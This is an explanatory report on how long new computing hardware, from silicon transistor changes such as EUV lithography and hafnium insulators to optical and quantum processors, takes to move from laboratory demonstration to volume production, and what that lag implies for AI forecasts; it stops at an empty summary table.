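# How long new computing hardware takes to reach the market: optical and quantum processors, and what the delay means for AI timelines

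## Readiness levels and how a commercialisation lag is measured

Nearly all computers work with silicon transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Researchers have also built optical processors, which use light to do arithmetic, usually matrix multiplication, and quantum processors, which use qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The physical medium and device that carry out a computation are its *computing substrate*. New substrates tend to work in a laboratory years before anyone can buy them in quantity, and this delay is the *commercialisation lag*. Its length matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies train and run their models on very large numbers of chips, so a new substrate can help them only once someone sells it in large numbers.

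Suppose, then, that a chip works in a laboratory. When can a data centre buy thousands of it?

A *laboratory demonstration* is the first published device that performs the intended function, whatever its cost, lifetime or *yield* (the share of manufactured chips that meet their specification). A single chip can qualify, even if it was the best of fifty on its wafer and ran for one afternoon while a doctoral student kept adjusting the laser. The demonstration shows that the physics permits the computation, but it gives very little basis for predicting when a product will reach the market. Buyers want to know the price, which depends on yield, and one hand-picked chip is no evidence about the other forty-nine. They also want the chip to run day and night for years, and somebody has to write the software that lets their existing programs run on the new hardware.

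### Two scales of readiness

Engineers rate progress towards a usable product on two scales. One, *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), which NASA devised in the 1970s, runs from 1 to 9 and rates how thoroughly a technology has been demonstrated. At TRL 3 a team has a proof of concept, and at TRL 4 the parts work together in a laboratory. TRL 6 requires a prototype that works in realistic surroundings, and TRL 7 requires one that works where the product will actually be used. At TRL 9 the finished system has worked in service. Most laboratory demonstrations of new computing hardware are at about TRL 3 or 4.

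*Manufacturing readiness levels* (MRLs) run from 1 to 10 and describe to what extent a manufacturer can make a product at the required rate, quality and cost. A working group from the US Department of Defense and industry began developing them in 2004. The first three levels cover paper studies and early experiments. From level 4, the department's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* require increasingly strong evidence.

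At manufacturing readiness level (MRL) 4, a laboratory can produce the device. The team must also have set a target cost, worked out what drives it, and identified the special tools and skills that manufacturing would need. By MRL 6, the team builds a prototype system outside the laboratory, in conditions that partly resemble a shop floor. It has defined most of the manufacturing steps, though the design may still change considerably. At MRL 7, production staff do the work and no longer rely on laboratory support. They use approved materials, suppliers the maker has assessed and, where possible, production equipment.

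MRL 8 requires a *pilot line*, a small production line that tests whether a process can be repeated before the company commits to a full factory. The Department wants this line to match the real one, including its temperature, cleanliness and lighting. The maker has to show that its processes are under control and its supply chain is stable. It also has to check its cost model against actual data, and until then the product's cost is largely an estimate. At MRL 9 the maker has produced at a low rate, met its cost targets for that rate and held the important tolerances. At MRL 10 it produces at the full rate, unit costs meet their goals, and engineers make few changes beyond small improvements. *Volume production*, meaning continuous manufacture for paying customers at a stable yield and cost, corresponds roughly to MRL 10.

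Chips are often made in a *foundry*, a factory that manufactures other companies' designs. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2013), the semiconductor industry's joint planning document, credits foundries with the rise of profitable firms that design chips but don't make them. The inventors of a device built on a new substrate can use a factory already at the top of the readiness scale if the device fits a process that a foundry runs. If it needs an unfamiliar material, they must either persuade a foundry to develop a new process or build their own production line.

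MRLs come in a fixed order but are not evenly spaced, so a chip at level 5 is not necessarily halfway to market. The Department of Defense describes the levels as a "non-linear ordinal scale", and the step from 7 to 8 may take many times as long as the step from 3 to 4. iNEMI's *Manufacturing Readiness Levels (MRLs)*, a civilian version of the scale for the electronics industry, also describes a rating as a subjective, though expert, view. For both reasons, neither scale can be converted into years.

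### High on one scale, low on the other

The two ratings can differ for a scientific instrument built for a spacecraft. Specialists build it by hand over several years, and it earns TRL 9 once it has worked in flight. Because the space agency needs only one, nobody has shown that a factory could make even a second one at an acceptable price.

The opposite mismatch is harder to produce because the Department sets a minimum TRL for most of its manufacturing levels, such as TRL 7 for MRL 8 and TRL 9 for MRL 9 and 10. Under these rules, a complete product cannot be ready for the factory before it works, but its parts can be. A foundry may make an optical chip with a good yield even though the processor built around it has never run a customer's program. To interpret a rating, a reader therefore needs to know whether it describes the chip or the whole processor.

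A technology's readiness level also depends on its intended use. *Photonic Integrated Circuits for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) assesses light-guiding chips for a planned space telescope. It rates waveguides for visible and near-infrared light at TRL 4 to 5, but the work of qualifying such chips for the radiation, vacuum and vibration of space at only TRL 2 to 3. Some fields also adapt the definitions. A tiny quantum processor without error correction already counts as level 5 on a scale from the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, reproduced in *Building a Quantum-ready Ecosystem* (2023).

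High scores on both scales don't cover everything a data centre operator would want to know. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, adds three questions to the TRL and MRL: whether buyers have committed, whether the product meets a funded requirement, and whether its users are willing and able to adopt it. MITRE lists a scale for software as still to come. This is a large omission for a new kind of processor, because a chip that nobody can program will not sell, even if it is cheap and reliable.

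### The GAO study of 2010

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has examined what happens when a weapon's design advances faster than the ability to manufacture it. *DOD Can Achieve Better Outcomes by Standardizing the Way Manufacturing Risks Are Managed* (2010) analyses cost data on major weapons programmes as a group, then examines four systems with known cost and schedule trouble and two that were running to plan. It also compares defence practice with that of commercial manufacturers, including GE Healthcare, GE Aviation and Honeywell.

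Of the programmes that had entered production since 2000, nearly two-thirds reported that average unit costs rose by more than 5 percent after the decision to start production, and 32 percent reported a rise of at least 11 percent. Larger orders do not explain all of these increases. The army's estimate for the Black Hawk helicopter rose by $2.3 billion, or 13 percent per aircraft, with no increase in the number of helicopters since 2005. More than half of the programmes then in production had also been delayed after the decision.

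GAO traced much of the trouble to the planning and design phases, when programmes paid too little attention to manufacturing, managed their suppliers poorly and employed too few people who understood production. The contractor for one of the four troubled systems, a ballistic missile interceptor called the Exoatmospheric Kill Vehicle, was under orders to deploy quickly and began production before finishing qualification testing. Engineers assembled the early lots by hand, so the vehicles differed from one another, which will make them hard to refurbish. In a helicopter upgrade, low-rate production began before the operational tests were complete, and workers had to correct faults on aircraft already on the assembly line. The official reviews were poorly suited to catching these problems. Of the 759 questions on the Department's checklist for a preliminary design review, 27 dealt with core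 manufacturing matters; the MRL checklist for the same stage had 169.

The commercial firms started earlier. GE Healthcare wanted a better scintillator, the material in a CT scanner that turns X-rays into visible light. In 2001 its chemists began developing compositions at laboratory scale. They consulted the manufacturing side from the start, because even the material with the best optical properties would be useless if the company could not produce it with sufficient yield. After testing thousands of candidates, the company built a pilot plant, then a larger one, and then a full-scale factory that was ready 18 months before the product's launch.

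GAO singled out one difference in when manufacturing processes had to be under control. The commercial firms required statistical control, with stable output and predictable defects, before they decided to start production. The Department's proposed criteria required control, with yield and rate targets met, only at MRL 9, after that decision.

The percentages probably don't carry over to computer chips. Missiles and helicopters sell in small numbers to one customer. GAO also picked its four troubled programmes because they were troubled, and its companies partly because they had won awards for quality, so the contrast is sharper than it would be in a random sample. The order of events carries over better. A working design can have a manufacturing problem that doesn't show until somebody tries to make many copies. To find it sooner, a maker has to spend time and money on pilot lines first,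 and that time is part of the lag.

Congress requires major defence programmes to use MRLs or a comparable standard, under Public Law 111-383 as quoted by US Army ManTech, the army's manufacturing technology programme. The Department released a new edition of its MRL handbook in 2025, according to DSIAC's *New Release* (2025).

### Where a lag starts and where it ends

A readiness level describes a technology on one date. A lag needs two dates, and there are several reasonable candidates for each.

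A commercialisation lag can be measured from the idea (the first publication of the principle), the first device (a laboratory demonstration) or the first full prototype (a complete machine that does the whole job). It can end at the first sale, volume production, price parity or majority use. The first sale is the easiest of these to date but the weakest sign of commercialisation, since the customer may be a university that wants one unit to experiment on. Volume production is a stricter test. Price parity comes when the new substrate matches the old one in *price-performance*, the computation obtained per unit of money. Majority use comes when more than half of the buyers in the market choose the new substrate.

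Each of these needs a test that an outsider could apply. The chip industry had a fairly exact test for production. In ITRS (2000), the year on a table normally meant the year when a site with production tooling first shipped more than 10,000 units a month, with a second company starting production within three months. That threshold is sensible for memory chips, but a machine that sells ten units a year at several million dollars each would never reach it, so the end event has to suit the product.

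The measured lag depends heavily on which two events are chosen as its start and end. In an invented example, a processor computes with sound waves in a crystal. A physicist publishes the idea in 1990, a laboratory shows the first device in 1998, and a company completes a full prototype in 2005. The company makes its first sale in 2010 and reaches volume production in 2013. The processor reaches price parity in 2016 and majority use in 2020. The table gives the lag in years between every pair of events.

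| Start event | First sale (2010) | Volume production (2013) | Price parity (2016) | Majority use (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea (1990) | 20 | 23 | 26 | 30 |
| First device (1998) | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 |
| Full prototype (2005) | 5 | 8 | 11 | 15 |

A technology that took 5 years to go from prototype to market may also have taken 30 years to win over its market. A bare statement that new hardware "takes twenty years" is therefore close to meaningless, and two such statements can be compared only if they use the same starting and ending events. From here on, the starting event is the laboratory demonstration unless the text names another.

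### The lag that remains

Forecasting whether a substrate will matter in the next ten years requires its *remaining lag*, the part of the commercialisation lag still to come, rather than the whole lag. In 2008 the sound-wave processor was ten years past its first device and five years from volume production, a whole lag of 15 years. A forecaster who reasoned in 2008 that such hardware takes 15 years, and so could not matter within a decade, would have been wrong because ten of those years had already passed.

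Industry roadmaps usually give the lag remaining from their publication date. In 2013, the ITRS placed logic devices that compute with spin waves, a magnetic effect, on its 7-to-15-year horizon, measured from 2013 rather than from the first such device. Roadmap dates also vary in how well supported they are. The 2011 ITRS used red for entries with no known manufacturable solution and described the red numbers as warnings rather than targets.

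Subtracting the years already elapsed from the typical total lag tends to underestimate the remaining lag. Suppose three earlier technologies took 10, 20 and 30 years, an average of 20, and a new one has already waited 15. Subtraction gives 5 more years. But the new technology has outlasted the 10-year case, so only the other two are still comparable. They average 25 years, which leaves 10. Even this estimate assumes that the technology will reach the market, because a device that never leaves the laboratory has no lag to include in the average.

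## How long changes to silicon chips took to reach the factory

To estimate how much longer a new kind of computing hardware will take to reach the market, forecasters need earlier technologies to compare it with, and changes to silicon chips are among the best documented. Chipmakers have changed the transistor's materials and shape several times, as well as the machines that print it. For many of these changes, a paper describes the first working device and a product launch marks the first use in a factory.

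A transistor has a terminal called the *gate*, whose voltage controls whether current flows through a strip of silicon called the *channel*. A thin insulator separates the two. Factories use light to print the pattern of transistors onto a silicon wafer, a process called *lithography*. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists six improvements to transistors or lithography to support a forecast about AI, and dates each one from its first prototype to high-volume manufacture.

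| Improvement | What changed | First prototype | High-volume manufacture | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | Stretching or squeezing the silicon lets charge move faster | 1991–92 | 2003 | about 12 |
| Immersion lithography | A liquid between lens and wafer allows finer printing | 1989 | 2007 | about 18 |
| Tri-gate transistor | The gate covers three sides of the channel | 1987 | 2011 | about 24 |
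| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | Light of much shorter wavelength prints finer features | Early 1990s (first large investments) | 2020 | about 25 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | The gate surrounds the channel completely | 1988 | 2022 | about 34 |
| Hafnium-oxide insulator | A new material separates gate and channel | 1967 | 2007 | about 40 |

The median lag is 24.5 years and the mean is 25.5, but the sample is casual. One author took the first six major transistor improvements of the past 20 years that came to mind, then looked for the prototypes on Google Scholar, and doesn't claim the search was exhaustive. Any of the six may have an older prototype, which would make the lag longer.

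### How well the dates hold up

The production dates are fairly solid. Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade* gives the same years as the table for strained silicon (2003) and hafnium insulators (2007). Another Semiconductor Digest article dates strained silicon's entry into products to 2004, a difference too small to matter. Physical evidence also supports the hafnium date. Semiconductor Digest reported analyst Dick James's description of an Intel server chip, taken apart around the end of 2007, that had a hafnium-based layer 1.2 to 2 nanometres (nm) thick. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024) dates the first commercial electronics made with EUV to 2019, a year before the table's date.

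Gate-all-around transistors were just arriving when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. Their 2022 date is for Samsung, and they expected the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to follow in 2025. TSMC did so in the fourth quarter of that year, according to Live in the Future's *IBM Packs 100 Billion Transistors on a Fingernail* (2026), a blog article that compiles dates from company announcements and news reports. TSMC's lag was therefore 37 years.

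The starting dates are less reliable. For strained silicon, the cited paper reports measurements of electrons in silicon on a silicon-germanium base, which stretches the silicon above it. Intel's *Strained Transistors* explains that the company instead wrapped a stressed film around one type of transistor and put silicon-germanium into the two ends of the other type. James (2017) recalls that strain from an underlying base layer never reached production. The 12 years therefore run from measurements on one device to factory production of a rather different one.

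The 24-year figure for the tri-gate transistor counts from a 1987 device. Counting from the FinFET, a more similar device that a Berkeley group built in 1998, gives 13 years. People who worked on these transitions tend to quote figures closer to 13. McLellan (2017), in *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors*, recalls experts, probably from IBM, telling a conference course that FinFETs and copper wiring each took 10 years to go from academic success to volume production. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the ITRS for many years, allowed 10 years for research and about 15 in total. He thought extra money could buy more people and equipment but not more time.

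### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Shorter wavelengths of light print finer features. When the Dutch company ASML started making lithography machines in 1984, chipmakers were printing with 436 nm light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost everything absorbs it, so the machine has to make and use it in a high vacuum and focus it with mirrors.

The optics worked early. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, read about new mirrors made of many thin layers that could reflect EUV light. He used them to focus the first EUV images and reported the result in 1986 to an audience he later called "highly skeptical", according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got a similar reception in the United States and went home intending never to mention the subject again. A week later, a call from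 William Brinkman of Bell Labs led to funding from the US Department of Energy, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project.

Intel and other chipmakers then formed a consortium to pay for development. By the mid-1990s the American industry was working jointly on lithography at 193 nm and on possible extensions down to 13 nm (Spencer and Seitz, *Engines of Progress*, 1997). ASML began its own programme in 1997, and a small team there started work on a prototype in 2001. In August 2006 the company announced that it had shipped two prototypes to research centres in Leuven, Belgium, and Albany, New York (ASML, 2006).

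No one sold a product made with EUV until 2019, although the technology had looked nearly finished to outsiders about a decade earlier. The Albany centre made test chips with its machine in the spring of 2008, and by that September ASML (2008) had five orders for production machines. A pre-production machine reached Samsung in 2010.

ASML's lithography machines were too slow for chipmakers, who could justify the expense only if a machine printed enough wafers an hour. That rate depends on how bright the light is. ASML had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but the German optics firm Zeiss dealt with those fairly quickly, and the light source proved much harder. To make the light, a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each droplet twice, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. After some early success, the engineers thought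 the job might be easier than expected. But the source fell short of ASML's published targets for years afterwards, and customers complained openly at conferences.

In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's research for five years and took stakes in the company in return. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the Californian firm that was developing the EUV light source. The source eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. The turning point in productivity came in 2016, according to an interview published by TRUMPF, which supplies the lasers. Chipmakers also had to adapt their design software, the masks that carry the pattern and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phones, the first commercial products with EUV-made chips, went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had led ASML's programme from the start, admitted that he had once predicted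 volume production for 2006.

Slow EUV machines had to compete with an existing method that kept improving, so chipmakers could wait. By 2010 they could make 22 nm features by exposing a wafer several times with the older 193 nm light, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*.

The EUV lag varies widely with the starting event. If 2020 is the end point, the lag is 34 years from Kinoshita's images, 14 years from ASML's 2006 prototypes, and 10 years from its 2010 machine. ASML calls the 2010 machine its "first prototype" on a history page, which conflicts with its 2006 press release. The 25 years in the table is a rough count from the first serious corporate investment, since counting from the early 1990s would give 27 years or more.

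### Hafnium-oxide insulators

For about four decades the insulator between gate and channel was silicon dioxide, and chipmakers made it thinner with each generation of chips. The gate's control over the channel depends on the capacitance between them, which is proportional to *k/t*, where *t* is the insulator's thickness and *k*, its dielectric constant, measures how well the material concentrates an electric field. Thinning the insulator therefore made the transistor a better switch. By 2003, however, the insulator was 1.2 nm thick, or about five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an account by four of the Intel engineers involved, reports that this leakage had grown about a hundredfold in two years.

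Engineers solved this by using a material with a higher *k*, called a *high-k* insulator. Silicon dioxide has a *k* of about 3.9. An insulator with six times that *k* can be six times as thick and keep the same capacitance, and far fewer electrons get through.

One candidate, hafnium oxide, had been tried in transistors as early as the 1960s. *MOS transistors with anodically formed metal oxides as gate insulators* (Witt, Huber and Delivorias, 1967) describes transistors that used it to increase their gain. *Sputtered Thin Film Research*, another team's report from the 1970s, covers its use in transistors meant to withstand radiation. The test devices were fairly stable but slowly trapped electric charge at high voltages. Trapped charge makes a transistor's behaviour drift over time. A reliability specialist told Physics Today for *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors*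 (2008) that, because of this problem, engineers long thought no high-k insulator could become a commercial product.

Intel began looking for a replacement around 1996. The following year the industry's roadmap drew wide attention to the problem, and two research consortia funded a centre where researchers from 14 universities tested hundreds of combinations of materials. For the first two years, every material Intel tried performed badly, again because of trapped charge. Its engineers found that their deposition methods left the film slightly uneven, with gaps where charge collected. They switched to atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Films of hafnium and zirconium compounds made this way were much more stable.

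The team then built complete transistors, which were worse than the old ones. They needed too much voltage to switch on, and current moved through them slowly. The engineers traced both faults to the silicon gate. Vibrations in the new insulator were slowing electrons in the channel, and a gate with a much higher density of electrons would screen out the vibrations. Metal has that density, and it also bonds better with the insulator. But a processor contains two kinds of transistor, so the team had to find two metals with suitable electrical properties. By mid-2003 it had working transistors of both kinds, which Intel announced that November.

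These were still research devices, made separately on a three-year-old production process. Nobody had yet combined the two kinds on one wafer, and the yield was unknown. The usual order of steps was also a problem because factories normally make the gate before a step that damages the wafer, then repair the damage with strong heat that many suitable metals cannot survive. Intel chose to add the metal after the heating, which meant putting down a temporary layer and later removing it. Many competitors thought this departed too far from normal practice.

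In late 2004, Intel decided to use the new transistor in its next generation of processors. It produced a fully working memory chip with more than a billion of these transistors in January 2006, and the first processors a year later. Volume production began in the second half of 2007. Gate leakage fell more than tenfold, and Mark Bohr of Intel said the change added about 3 percent to the cost of each wafer.

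Work on hafnium was not continuous over the 40 years. For most of the first three decades, silicon dioxide worked well enough that chipmakers had little reason to solve hafnium's problems. Intel's part took about 11 years from the start of its search, and only four from the first research transistors that worked properly. A long lag can mean that a technology is hard to manufacture or that its buyers don't yet need it, and hafnium's lag had both causes.

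### Why some changes took only three to five years

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention one change that went much faster. A hard disk stores data as magnetised spots, and a head passing over them reads the data from changes in electrical resistance. They say that heads based on tunnel magnetoresistance, in which electrons tunnel through a thin insulator between two magnetic layers, took about 5 years to go from breakthrough to mass production, depending on how one counts, but they give no dates. They also point out that the change was small, describing it as replacing a layer of chromium between two layers of iron with a layer of magnesium oxide.

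The delay looks even shorter for IBM's test chips. IBM sold its chip factories in 2014 but still does research, and it has repeatedly been first to show a chip of a new *node*, the industry's name for a generation of manufacturing technology. Live in the Future compares the dates of these demonstrations with the dates of TSMC's first volume production.

| Node | IBM's test chip | First volume production | Gap |
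|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | July 2015 | Second quarter of 2018 | about 3 years |
| 5 nm | June 2017 | Second quarter of 2020 | about 3 years |
| 2 nm | May 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 4.5 years |

In June 2026 IBM showed a 0.7 nm chip and suggested that production could begin in as little as five years.

These gaps are less informative than they seem about how fast an invention reaches the factory. TSMC and Samsung were already developing their own 7 and 5 nm nodes, so much of the work was under way before IBM showed its chips. Chips with the same node name can also use different transistors. IBM introduced its nanosheet transistor, a gate-all-around design, in 2017, the year of its 5 nm chip. TSMC did not adopt nanosheets until its 2 nm node, about eight years later, and that delay is a better measure of how long the transistor itself took.

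Each of the quick cases was a drop-in change to an existing production line. The disk-head makers changed the material of one layer. The foundries that produced the new nodes already had silicon wafers, trained staff and customers waiting for the next generation. Intel's last four years of work on hafnium also count as a quick case, because the company could test the new transistors on a process it was already running. Chipmakers are reluctant to change established technologies and workflows, according to SGInnovate's *Why some chip technologies make it to production* (2026), an investor's account of an industry panel. With a drop-in change, they have relatively little to alter.

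EUV's successor is a partial example. ASML modified the optics to print finer features, and in 2022 it planned to ship the first machines for research at the end of 2023. *ASML Unveils Ultra-Efficient EUV Chipmaking Lithography Tools* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an ASML executive said in February 2026 that the new machine was ready for high-volume use. That is slightly later than the company's forecast of 2025, and being ready doesn't mean that volume production has begun. Still, the original EUV machine took 13 years to go from prototype to product.

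Being drop-in changes can't fully explain why the quick cases were quick, because the six slow cases were also changes to existing silicon lines. The quick cases are also timed from a later point, when a company with manufacturing experience has a device close to the one it wants to sell and most of the unsuccessful attempts are over. Timing the slow cases from a similar point shows how much this matters.

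| Improvement | Later starting event | Years to volume manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Hafnium-oxide insulator | Intel's transistors with metal gates, 2003 | 4 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | IBM's nanosheet transistor, 2017 | 5 |
| Strained silicon | Unchanged | 12 |
| Tri-gate transistor | Berkeley's FinFET, 1998 | 13 |
| EUV lithography | ASML's prototypes, 2006 | 14 |
| Immersion lithography | Unchanged | 18 |

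For the same six technologies, the median lag falls from 24.5 years to 12.5, and the mean from 25.5 to 11. If every lag has to start at the laboratory demonstration, EUV's becomes 34 years and the median rises to 29. The longer figures are the right comparison for a substrate that exists only as a published laboratory device. The shorter ones fit better once a manufacturer has built a prototype close to the intended product.

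### Limits of the six cases

Every technology in the table succeeded, but chipmakers dropped others. One was the fully silicided gate, a simpler rival to Intel's metal gates, which nearly every company had abandoned by late 2006. Whole computing technologies have also failed to displace silicon. Leaving out these failures makes the typical wait look too short. The way the technologies were chosen may have the opposite effect, because the improvements that come to mind first are probably the famous and difficult ones.

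Six lags are also a very small sample. If they were a random sample of all successful chip improvements, the chance that all six would fall on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent. We could then be roughly 97 percent confident that the true median lies between the shortest and longest lags observed, 12 and 40 years. But the sample was not random, and the lags are not fully independent, since the gate-all-around transistor develops the same idea as the tri-gate.

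Finally, all six are changes within silicon. A processor with a hafnium insulator runs the same programs as its predecessor, and its designers use much the same tools. The maker of a new substrate may have to supply the programs and tools as well as the chip. That would probably take longer, but these cases can't be used to estimate how much longer.

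## What statistical studies say about innovation lags

Six silicon technologies are too few to show what lag is normal. Other studies have measured lags over far larger samples, in some cases millions of patents, but hardly any of them focus on computing hardware. Their average lags range from under 4 years to 44. Much of that spread comes from differences in which events the studies treat as the start and end of the lag.

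### From academic research to a first product

For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. Without recent academic research, the firms would have developed about a tenth of these substantially later or not at all. For that tenth, the first commercial introduction came an average of about 7 years after the academic research ended. In a later survey of innovations from 1986 to 1994, the average was about 6 years.

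Mansfield's definition of "recent" keeps these averages low. He counted only research done within 15 years of the product's introduction, so a product that drew on 20-year-old research could not count toward the average. Applying the same limit to the six silicon technologies would leave only strained silicon, at 12 years. He also measured each lag only to the product's first introduction, which is an early endpoint.

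*Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2019) studied companies that supply CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which often orders equipment that nobody has made before. The companies received their first orders at different times between 1995 and 2008, which allowed a comparison of existing suppliers with future ones. Suppliers patented more, but the effect took five to eight years to appear. These years cover what economists call the *gestation lag*, the time from the start of a research project to its completion. The *application lag*, from completion to commercial use, is additional.

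James Adams, another economist, estimated how long academic research takes to affect productivity across whole manufacturing industries. In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), he counted academic papers by field and weighted them by the scientists each industry employed. The delay was roughly 20 years for academic science and roughly 10 for engineering and computer science.

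Adams's 10-year lag for computer science is a weak guide to new computing hardware, because much of the field consists of methods that need no new factory and his data come from the middle of the twentieth century. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, also considers Adams's statistical methods outdated. Clancy's own rule of thumb is 20 years from a basic discovery to its technological effect in a rich economy, based on studies of research funding and productivity and on the papers that patents cite.

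### Papers and the patents that cite them

US patent applicants must disclose earlier work relevant to the invention, including scientific papers. The age of those papers is a rough measure of how long research takes to reach inventors.

Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation*, found 13.1 million citations to papers in the text of US patents. The cited papers were 16.6 years old on average, compared with 14.4 years for those listed on the patents' front pages. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, did a similar analysis of research on how people interact with computers, and found an average lag of 10.5 years across about 70,000 citations to papers from four leading conferences. For other parts of computer science, they found average lags of 17 years for AI, 13 for language processing and 10 for computer vision.

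Other studies report much shorter lags. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found that patent applications came about 6 years after the papers they cited directly, according to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Jones's business school. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports an even shorter lag for projects funded by the European Research Council.

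The European figure is low partly because it leaves out waits that had not ended when the counting stopped, a problem called *right-censoring*. The projects won their funding between 2007 and 2016, and the results came out by January 2023, so a paper published in 2018 could enter the average only if its wait was about five years or less. If half of all papers wait 5 years for a patent and half wait 15, someone who checks after 10 years will report an average of 5, although the true average is 10.

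Cao and colleagues first counted forward from each paper to the first patent that cited it, and found an average lag of about 7.5 years. The average rose to 10.4 years when they kept only papers published before 2000, which had had more time to be cited. For their main result, they instead counted backwards from each patent to the papers it cites, because the ages of those papers are known as soon as the patent exists.

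Counting backwards from patents to the papers they cite also introduces a bias. Cao and colleagues found that the median lag grew from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. But the papers they studied start in 1980, so a 1989 patent could cite papers at most nine years old, while a 2014 patent could cite papers up to 34 years old. Some of the increase is therefore due to how young the field was. Marx and Fuegi also found that lags lengthened across patents from all fields, and they link this to the growing number of papers.

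Citations are an imperfect record of influence. Patent examiners add some of them, and in the study of computer interfaces, the citations examiners added were about 6 years old on average, compared with 11.8 for those the inventors added. In a preliminary paper, Arts and Melluso compared the wording of patents and papers and found that patents often reuse an idea without citing its source, particularly when the source is old, so citation lags probably understate the true delay.

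Researchers who patent their own work are much quicker. In 2018 the lag between a paper and a patent citing it was under 6.3 years when an inventor on the patent had also written the paper, and over 14.6 years when none had. Inventors who wrote the paper already know how to make the technology work, while others have to find the paper and learn how. In both cases the lag is measured only to the patent, which may never lead to a product.

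### The thirty-year rule in computing

Two US National Academies reports from the 1990s contain a chart of how computing research grew into industries. Gray (1999) reproduces part of it in *What Next?*, the text of a Turing Award lecture, and says that research took five to ten years to become a product, and the product took another five to ten to become a billion-dollar industry. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, followed this pattern. Relational databases, now the standard way to store business records, were researched for nearly a decade before anyone sold one.

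The chart shows that research took 10 to 20 years to grow into a large industry. It covers only research areas that did become industries, and many of them are software, so a forecast for a new kind of chip based on it would probably be too optimistic.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee proposed a longer figure in the *Washington Post* in July 2013. As quoted in Mother Jones' *Why It Takes So Long to Move From Concept to Commercial Success*, Lee wrote that a breakthrough in computing typically takes thirty years to go from the first laboratory prototype to "commercial ubiquity", an idea he credited to the computer scientist Bill Buxton. In Lee's account, researchers spend a decade or more refining an invention, and companies can then need another decade to make a viable product. Winning over the public takes the remaining years.

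The mouse fits this rule well. Drobnis (2013), in *Thirty years from prototype to product…the mouse*, quotes Lee's dates. Engelbart built the first prototype in 1963 and demonstrated it in public in 1968. Apple released the first successful computer with a mouse in 1984, and Windows 95 completed its adoption in 1995. That is 32 years from the prototype to Windows 95, but only 16 from the public demonstration to Apple's computer.

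Manufacturing problems caused part of the mouse's delay in reaching the market. The version that Xerox's research centre had built was too expensive and fragile to sell, and Jim Sachs, who worked on the cheaper version for Apple, regarded it as a laboratory instrument. Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Mouse* recounts that he and his colleagues had to simplify the mechanism, choose sturdier and cheaper materials and make the device easier to manufacture. Another cause, according to Kevin Drum of Mother Jones, was that a mouse is of little use without a graphical display, and affordable processors could not run a good one until the late 1980s.

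Lee's second example is the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which began operating in 1969. Americans widely adopted internet access around 2000, about 31 years later. The match is imperfect because the ARPANET was a working network from the start rather than a laboratory prototype. Widespread home internet access also required millions of people to buy a computer.

The third example, self-driving cars, was a forecast. Lee counted from 2005, when a car first drove itself over a long distance, and expected commercial self-driving cars in the 2020s and wide adoption in the 2030s. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the first part of the forecast has held up, but it is too early to check the second.

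In the study by Cao and colleagues, the paper that patents cited most often describes a 1985 multi-touch tablet, which could track several fingers at once. Apple's iPhone brought multi-touch to a mass market 22 years later, in 2007. The mouse took 21 years to go from its first prototype to a successful product.

Lee's rule describes a handful of famous successes fairly well, but they can't establish what is typical. Its endpoint, adoption by the public, suits a product like the mouse but is less useful for AI hardware, because a new processor could affect AI as soon as a few large companies bought it in quantity.

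### Spread between countries, and a comparison with energy

Economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2014) found the longest average lag when they traced a set of major technologies across many countries. Clancy reports that the average lag from invention to adoption was 44 years across all the countries and technologies, but adds that the set of technologies may not be representative.

For an independent estimate, Clancy calculated that average world income, growing at its usual 2.2 percent a year, would take about 60 years to reach the level of the leading scientific countries. A similar comparison of life expectancy gave about 48 years, and Clancy chose 54 as a compromise. Adding the 20 years from discovery to technology gives 74 years before an average year of science benefits the average person in the world.

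These long lags matter for global health and income but little for AI chips, because a handful of companies in a few rich countries buy most of the chips. Those companies can train models on a new processor before it reaches the average country.

Energy is a closer comparison in one respect, since new power technologies also need expensive factories and face cautious buyers. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, compiled case histories of technologies that supply or use energy and found that the time from invention to widespread deployment ranged from 20 years to almost 70. However, a power station runs for decades, and its owner has little reason to replace it early. Data centres replace their processors every few years, so they can adopt a better chip sooner.

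### Why the figures need not conflict

The table puts the main results in order of length.

| Study | Start event | End event | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
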